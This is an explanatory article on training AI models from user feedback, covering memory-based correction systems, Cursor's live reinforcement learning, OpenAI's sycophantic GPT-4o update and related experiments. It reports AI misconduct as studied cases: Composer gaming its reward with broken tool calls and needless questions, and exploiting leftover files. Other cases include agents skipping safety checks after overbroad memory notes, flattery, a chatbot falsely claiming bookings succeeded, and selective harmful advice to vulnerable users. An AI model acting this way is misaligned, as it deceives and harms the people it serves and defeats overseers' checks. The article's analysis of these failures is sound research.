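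Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, apply a similar signal to logs from a shopping agent at the Chinese retailer JD.com. They first have a language model sort customers' follow-up messages and discard those where the customer changed the subject or gave up. They also train on what customers bought, and report better recommendations on real shopping logs. However, the logs show how customers responded to the old agent, and they might respond differently to the retrained one.

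### What the simulated users could not test

TellOnce's 29 checks and the main training data in Kleine Buening and colleagues' study came from real people. But simulated users gave the corrections in TellOnce's larger tests and in all of LiveAsset's tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person. The language model that played the user also judged the replies, and after 50 interactions it preferred the adapted model's replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time.

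Zhou and colleagues checked their simulation against the records of five AI researchers. The simulated user spoke up at 95.3% of the moments when the researcher had made a correction, but expressed the same preference in only 66.8% of them. In the other third, the agent would have learned something different from what the person wanted. LiveAsset's simulated users could also see the criteria later used for scoring. High scores show that the agent retained those criteria and acted on them. A real user might have only a vague idea of what a good result looks like, or change their mind halfway through.

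The simulations also do not show how an agent's improvement affects the user's later feedback. In the main tests of TellOnce and LiveAsset, the lessons stayed fixed once learning ended, and no user continued to correct the agent. A real user whose agent now follows most instructions may inspect its work less often. Violations that the checker misses would then go uncorrected, and the system would have less feedback to learn from.

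### One overbroad correction in each system

A system can cause trouble by applying an ordinary remark too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, and most turned the remark into a standing rule.

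The researchers then gave agents those notes during simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on task type.

Correcting the wording of the notes would not fully solve the problem. When the agents received the original transcript, which shows that the remark concerned a minor chore, they still skipped the check in 10–60% of runs. Liang and colleagues distinguish writing a memory too broadly from applying it too broadly. They also found that a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, so reading the notes is not a sufficient safeguard.

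The designs of the three systems compared here suggest what each would do with the comment "no need to check with me", though Liang and colleagues did not test these systems.

TellOnce should decline to store the remark as a lasting rule because the remark's scope is unclear. In a test with 24 instructions of unclear scope, two of three models declined every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in only 18 cases. If the system did store a general rule against asking for confirmation, its checker could treat a sensible question about a payment as a violation and prompt the agent to remove it. The validation step might not catch this, because it tests whether a check matches the rule, and the rule itself may misstate what the user meant.

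LiveAsset would record that the remark arose during a clean-up of unimportant files. A payment request should not match that situation, and even if it did, the checker could use the explanation to conclude that the requirement does not apply. This protection depends on the quality of the explanation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how a condition can get lost. An agent had stored advice from earlier science tasks to use a heat source whenever a substance had to change state, although some changes require cooling.

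Storing explicit conditions seems to help. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested agents on tasks that looked familiar but where the old correction was wrong. Its system used memory harmfully in 11.8% of cases. The rate was 34.2% in an experiment that the paper presents as evidence for storing explicit conditions.

**Learning from follow-up messages** would make the agent less likely to ask its question in similar conversations. The method doesn't record which situations a correction applies to, so how far the change extends depends on how the model generalises. One remark among 50,000 logged exchanges would probably have little effect. But if many users tell the agent to stop asking during minor chores, the combined effect could be that the new version asks less often for everyone.

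The systems also differ in how easily someone could find and undo the mistake.

| System | Whom the mistake affects | How to find it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TellOnce | One user, in every task within the rule's scope | Read the rule and the feedback stored with it | Retract or change the rule explicitly |
| LiveAsset | One user, in requests that match the stored situation | Read the requirement and follow its links to the original messages | Make a new correction that contradicts it |
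| Learning from follow-up messages | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Test the model's behaviour, then recompute the signal for logged messages | Train on opposite feedback or restore an earlier checkpoint |

A TellOnce user can easily think they have changed a rule when they have not. The system treats "be detailed this time" as a temporary exception and keeps the stored preference for short answers. Similarly, telling the agent to ask before one particular payment may leave the general rule in place for the next. To change the rule, the user would have to say that the agent should ask from now on. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes another option for systems that store text, in which the user complains about the memory itself and the system searches for the record responsible and edits it.

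When a mistaken correction has been trained into a model's weights, there is no record to edit. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that training can still reverse a learned preference. After 250 interactions, their simulated user began to want the opposite style, and the model soon adapted. This worked because the simulated user consistently objected to the old style. Their method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to manipulate the model, so the feedback that reverses a mistake could itself be misleading. Restoring an earlier checkpoint is more certain, but it also removes everything useful the model has learned since. To remove only the mistaken corrections, the provider would have to identify them in its logs, restore a checkpoint from before they were used in training, and retrain without them.

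## A coding assistant retrained on what its users accept

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor of the same name, avoids training on outdated logs by releasing retrained models within hours and collecting new responses. On 12 September 2025, it published Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, about a model that suggests a developer's next edit. On 26 March 2026, it published Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, about a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Both are Cursor's accounts of its own products. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The editor is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

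### When Tab should make a suggestion

Whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change to the code. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the developer can press the Tab key to accept it. In September 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Developers accept or reject suggestions as they work, so Cursor gets far more feedback than a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings.

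Wrong suggestions distract developers, and sometimes a developer's next step is impossible to predict. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a filter for such cases. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

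In the engineers' simplified example, they want the model to show a suggestion only if developers would accept it at least 25% of the time. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, then on average a suggestion earns

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is above zero only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, compared with 0 for showing nothing, so training makes the model more likely to show it. A suggestion with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model becomes less likely to show it. The engineers set the threshold by choosing the rewards, and it would be 15% if an accepted suggestion earned 0.85 and a rejected one −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part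 of the code and suggest more there.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. The post does not give the old accept rate, but suppose it was 30% and the 28% is a relative increase. Of 100 suggestions from the old model, developers would accept 30 and reject 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and developers would accept about 38% of them, or 30, and reject 49. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changes whatever the old accept rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Developers therefore got fewer interruptions, but these figures do not show that they got a larger number of useful suggestions.

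### Why each round needs fresh data

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that lets the model vary its outputs at random. The method calculates

direction of improvement = average of (reward × direction that makes the output more likely),

where a "direction" is a set of small changes to the model's weights. The average has to cover outputs from the model in training, in the proportions in which that model produces them. Each update changes those proportions, so the responses that Cursor has already collected describe the previous checkpoint.

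Suppose that in a certain situation the previous checkpoint suggested a loop 90% of the time and a library function 10% of the time, and the new checkpoint does the reverse. The old log contains nine responses to the loop for each response to the function, although the new checkpoint rarely suggests the loop. Cursor could correct for this by giving each response to the function a weight of 9 and each response to the loop a weight of 1/9, but the result would depend heavily on a few responses. This correction cannot help with suggestions that the old checkpoint never made.

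The company therefore releases the new checkpoint and waits for developers to respond to it. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

Fresh data also reflect changes in developers' habits, which can be a disadvantage. Suppose careful developers accept a flawed suggestion 20% of the time. Under the example reward, the model learns not to show it. If the same developers come to rely on Tab and start accepting the suggestion 30% of the time, training will favour showing it, although the code is no better.

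### From a coding session to a new Composer

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a developer's request. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, which fits the poor results other researchers had with simulated patients and customers. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes behave differently in a simulated environment than in real use. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on sessions with real developers, a method it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

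Each round starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns the developers' responses into reward signals and uses them to update all the model's weights. The engineers then run automated tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. They release the new version if it does not perform significantly worse than the old one. A round takes about five hours, so developers can receive several versions of Composer in one day.

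Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward signal on the podcast. However, *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor judges changes to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For another, a language model reads the user's next messages. Moving on to another feature suggests the agent did its job, while pasting in an error report suggests it failed.

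In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time RL raised the persistence of the agent's edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. If the first figure is a relative change and 70 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 72 would persist afterwards. The post gives neither the number of users nor margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are. The first two measures also resemble the responses that Cursor turns into rewards, so the test is good evidence that the training changed how developers responded, but weaker evidence that the code became more correct.

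Live training is noisier than simulated training. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. A real request usually gets only one attempt, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. Jackson and colleagues try to take all or almost all of these sessions from the current checkpoint, because old data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. For example, if developers preferred slightly shorter explanations, repeated training on the same log could keep shortening them even after they became too short, because the log would not include developers' responses to the newer explanations.

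Waiting for those responses leaves expensive chips idle, and Cassano calls the process "pretty inefficient". The process also cannot turn a poor model into a good one, because developers would stop using the poor model and Cursor would get no feedback. The company therefore uses simulated tasks to make a model good enough to release, then improves it with live data.

### How Composer gamed its reward

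A model games its reward when it learns in training to get more reward without doing its task better. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer's live training.

Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model could never receive a negative reward for them. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task, a real attempt receives −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, a real attempt receives 0.8 on average, so breaking the call has no advantage.

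Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The post describes this as deliberate, but the training method could produce it without intention. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely and other outputs more likely, and nothing made broken calls less likely until Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. The post does not explain how the engineers discovered the problem.

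In the other case, Composer learned in training to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but a question could not, because there was no code to judge. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made editing more attractive than asking another question. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. The engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to keep the editing rate stable.

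Tab's example reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is sensible because a developer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for a piece of work, and the reward needs to reflect that a model has failed to do it if it keeps asking unnecessary questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it easier to catch a model gaming its reward. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users object because they want to get something done, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The post adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

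Neither of Cursor's examples supports this argument well, because in both the reward did not match what users wanted. Developers may have been annoyed when a broken call interrupted their work, but Cursor discarded those interactions before training. The engineers noticed the needless questions through monitoring, while the reward was still reinforcing the behaviour. The live data were still useful because they gave the engineers something to monitor.

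Monitoring can also reveal when a model games simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which Composer had to rebuild a feature that another agent had deleted. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it recovered the interface of an outside software library by decompiling it, or turning its compiled form back into readable code. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, not through user complaints.

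### Faults that users accept

Cursor's argument is strongest for faults that developers notice quickly. In early 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the code crashed during that hour, the developer would probably undo the edit or paste in the error message, and training could make similar edits less likely.

A fault that nobody notices has the opposite effect. Suppose Composer can write a certain kind of function in two ways. The first produces an obvious fault in 10% of cases and no hidden faults. The second produces an obvious fault in 2% of cases and a hidden one in another 15%. If developers keep every edit without an obvious fault, they keep 90% of the first kind and 98% of the second. A reward for kept edits will favour the second way, although it produces faulty functions 17% of the time, compared with 10% for the first.

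Studies of public code show that faults often outlast such a short feedback period. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of code changes) by five AI assistants, including Cursor. They checked the code before and after each commit with programs that look for suspicious patterns. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems were still in the latest version of the code.

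Most of the problems were minor. About 89% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily break it. Human programmers introduce them too. But the study also describes a serious fault in an Intel project. GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the program failed when it reached that line. The maintainers took more than three weeks to fix this, long enough for about 100 rounds of Composer's training.

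The same paper cites research by He and colleagues on 807 software projects that adopted Cursor. The projects progressed faster for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. A developer pleased with the immediate progress may accept this complexity without noticing it, and that acceptance would not teach the model to write simpler code.

Measuring how long edits last could catch some faults that take longer to appear, but code can survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to its quality. A bad edit may remain for years in a file that nobody opens, for example. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked code from AI agents and people in 215 open-source projects. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would modify the agents' code than the code itself was.

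The result also depends on how researchers measure survival. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of code from the same projects. When they treated every line as independent, people appeared to modify code from Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, this was true in only 3 of the 22. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, almost never appeared to be modified sooner than human code. A rise in Cursor's Keep Rate is therefore easier to interpret if the company also reports which files the edits were in and how it counted changes.

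Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. In a study of tens of thousands of its users, Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also found that acceptance varied with developers' habits and projects. If Cursor weights every response equally, a product's heaviest users will have the most influence on its next version.

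### Suggestions that users never see

A rejection gives Cursor some information about a suggestion, even if the developer had little time to consider it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found that when a tool displayed suggestions without delay, developers dismissed 8.3% of them within 0.3 seconds, probably before reading them. With a delay that adapted to the developer's responses, the figure fell to 0.3%. If every rejection is counted against the code, a model could learn to withhold good suggestions because similar ones appeared at the wrong moment.

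If the editor doesn't show a suggestion, the company can't observe whether the developer would have liked it. This loss is easier to estimate before the company starts hiding suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used records of suggestions that programmers had already accepted or rejected, and found that a filter could hide 25% of them while ensuring that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. Of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 250, including about 12 that programmers would have accepted. Once the filter is in use, its operator no longer sees those 12 acceptances. Operators of medical systems lose the same kind of information when they stop showing recommendations that clinicians often override.

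The random variation in Cursor's training method partly solves this problem. Even if the Tab model has learned not to make suggestions in some situation, it may still occasionally make one, and if developers accept these suggestions often enough, training will make them more common. With 400 million requests a day, a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a suggestion would still produce plenty of evidence about common situations, but it might produce very little about a rare programming language or an unusual project. Cursor could measure what users miss by showing a small random sample of the suggestions the model would normally withhold.

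The 2023 paper also found that rewarding acceptance can favour partial completions over complete pieces of code. Developers have fewer reasons to reject a short suggestion, even if a longer one would save them more time. Cursor's real reward for Tab accounts for the size of a suggestion, which may counteract this tendency, but the company has not published the formula.

### Longer tasks and a larger model

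Jackson and colleagues expect agents to spend more time working in the background, so users may respond only every few hours. They think this less frequent feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A few weeks after Composer 2 launched, Cassano similarly said that Cursor was shortening its training rounds but would later have to lengthen them. A finished result also contains more code to check, so the results users accept could contain hidden faults more often.

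Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action deserves the reward. One bad tool call among hundreds may have almost no effect on the final result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to respond as it would have with the hint. This resembles the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, with a hint in place of the user's complaint. Cursor's version can correct mistakes that users never mention, provided the company has identified them.

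Neither the announcement of Composer 2.5 nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, mentions real-time RL. But Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5, a larger model than Composer, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with Cursor's agents. Grok 4.5 is also meant for financial and legal work, so programmers' habits may now influence a model that people in other professions use. The training data also accidentally included an early copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, one of the tests Cursor uses to decide whether to release a new version of Composer.

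## The ChatGPT update that learned from thumbs-up ratings

Unlike a developer who accepts faulty code and later sees it crash, a chatbot user who likes a flattering answer may never learn what was wrong with it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was so sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

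OpenAI explained the incident briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give further details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The new reward signal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which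 had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are

frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

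The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above one third. At a weight of 20%, the frank reply still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change moves another 20% of the weight to a signal that favours the flattering reply just as much, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though engineers who tested either change alone would have seen no problem.

OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used, and it called its diagnosis an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at the company concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That conclusion is firmer than the one OpenAI published, and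 neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a test in which engineers retrained the model without the ratings.

### Why the checks missed the flattery

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

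The safety evaluations mainly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a crime. They also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A person who shares a bad business plan is neither malicious nor in obvious danger, so an enthusiastic answer would not have failed these tests.

Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. After talking to the model, some told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem but did not report it as a formal reason to delay the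 launch.

For its last check, an A/B test with a small share of users, OpenAI compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. Employees told the Times that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH despite the testers' unease. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary named after OpenAI's post, Willison called this decision the biggest miss.

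The A/B test could not settle the disagreement because, like Cursor's test of Composer, it measured much the same responses that the training rewarded. Suppose that users rate answers higher both when they are more useful and when they are more flattering. Then

change in ratings = effect of usefulness + effect of flattery.

Training raises the total rating, whether through usefulness or flattery, and the A/B test measures that same total. If a new version loses 1 point for usefulness and gains 3 for flattery, its rating rises by 2 and it passes. Testing with more users would measure the rise more precisely but would not separate the two effects. The test can still detect faults that annoy users, but not faults that they reward with higher ratings.

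Testing several candidates makes this worse. When a company picks the version with the best ratings, it selects a second time for whatever raises ratings, including flattery. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the model praises a plan that experts consider poor. The testers' judgement was independent of the ratings, which is a good reason to take it seriously when the two conflict.

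### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. People who complained in public could describe a pattern across many answers, while those in the A/B test rated one answer at a time. This may partly explain why the two groups seemed to disagree so strongly.

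By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the chatbot too flattering. The company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback restores a whole checkpoint, including any existing faults.

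### Meta's test of "love" reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the incident cannot show what user ratings do on their own. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of user ratings in Meta's live AI chatbot. The experiment used Llama 3, so its exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

Users of the chatbot could press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to this prediction. Helpfulness and safety kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million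 prompts for each.

| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful in tone and used more exclamation marks, but its replies were about as long as before.

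The goodbyes were an example of reward hacking. People often add a love reaction as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on love reactions learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

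The Times reported that OpenAI's HH had the opposite fault and did too much to keep conversations going. Approval signals can therefore teach a model different habits, depending on when people give them and what else the company rewards.

If Meta had judged the three versions only by love reactions, the one that kept saying goodbye would have ranked first. The researchers saw the drawbacks because they also measured helpfulness and read the conversations. Their predictor of love reactions was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Across ten earlier versions, none trained directly for love reactions, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in real reactions. Han and colleagues concluded that such a predictor can help decide which models to release, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction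 following and safety.

They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. A share of replies with a heart that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. For thumbs-up ratings, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that the daily return rate in OpenAI's A/B test was not fully independent of the ratings either.

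Meta's experiment shows that a small reward for approval can change a model's personality and make its answers less helpful, which is part of what happened to GPT-4o. The experiment did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes.

### Harm aimed at a few users

An average rating can also rise while a small group of users gets dangerous answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users and models that are now old, mainly Llama-3-8B. In each round, language models playing users talked to the latest version of the chatbot and gave it good or bad ratings. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each round and stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

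The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. The chatbot behaved well in nearly all of them at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

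For the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot encouraged those users in, for example, drug use, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest total reward because most users would have punished the harmful advice.

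Ordinary tests are likely to miss such behaviour. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to nine in ten of the vulnerable 2% of users, only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. A benchmark might detect none of this behaviour if its questions contain no sign of a vulnerable user. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

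The remedies worked only partly. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they only slightly reduced the harm in therapy-like conversations. They did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

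Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would approve of harmful advice. They consider the advice task unrealistic for this reason. The experiment does show that a very small group of approving users can be enough for a model to learn to give such advice. OpenAI estimated after August 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody has shown that training on ratings caused these crises, but harm to so small a share of users would barely change an average over all of them.

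### New launch rules and later tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction.

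OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In its offline evaluation, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. These results may have the same weakness as the A/B test in April. If OpenAI used the same grading method for both the reward and the evaluation, the evaluation would miss any flattery that the grading method fails to detect. The system card does not explain how far the two differed. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This evidence is stronger because the replies came from ordinary use, but it still depends on what OpenAI counted as sycophantic.

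Later tests by other researchers find that sycophancy remains common. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight recent models in longer conversations and reports sycophancy failure rates from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Instructing GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first reduced its sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1% of cases, but raised its failures to show appropriate warmth from 0.9% to 15.5%. Training a model only against sycophancy could also make it too cold.

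There is little sign that sycophancy is steadily declining across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more considerations in support of users than against them, and newer models were neither better nor worse on average. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic from generation 2.0 to 2.5, then returned to about the earlier level in 3.0.

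Measured sycophancy depends on the test and on how people access the model. In a very small experiment described in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored 0% in 22 of 24 conditions on older sycophancy tests, but a newer test of whether a model protects the user's self-image still found some sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between chat apps and the interfaces that developers use, so tests through a developer interface may not reflect what ordinary users see.

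Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preference data are the source, and Williams and colleagues noted that models might already learn it from the text they train on before any preference training. The GPT-4o incident and Meta's experiment concern only what happens when a company adds users' approval to the reward of a model it has already trained.

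### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Flattery can also change how people feel about the chatbot. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises an experiment with 2,405 people by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make peace with the other person. They also trusted the chatbot more and wanted to use it again. They would probably rate it well, which would reinforce the flattery if the company trained on their ratings.

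When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. The company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

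OpenAI (2026) wrote in January that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a friendly tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This was another feedback loop, in which users became attached to GPT-4o's style and their attachment influenced the style of its successors. The loop ran through managers' decisions as well as training, so removing the thumbs-up signal would not have broken it. A warmer tone is not necessarily sycophantic, but the Stanford participants' trust in a flattering chatbot suggests that users struggle to notice when it becomes so.

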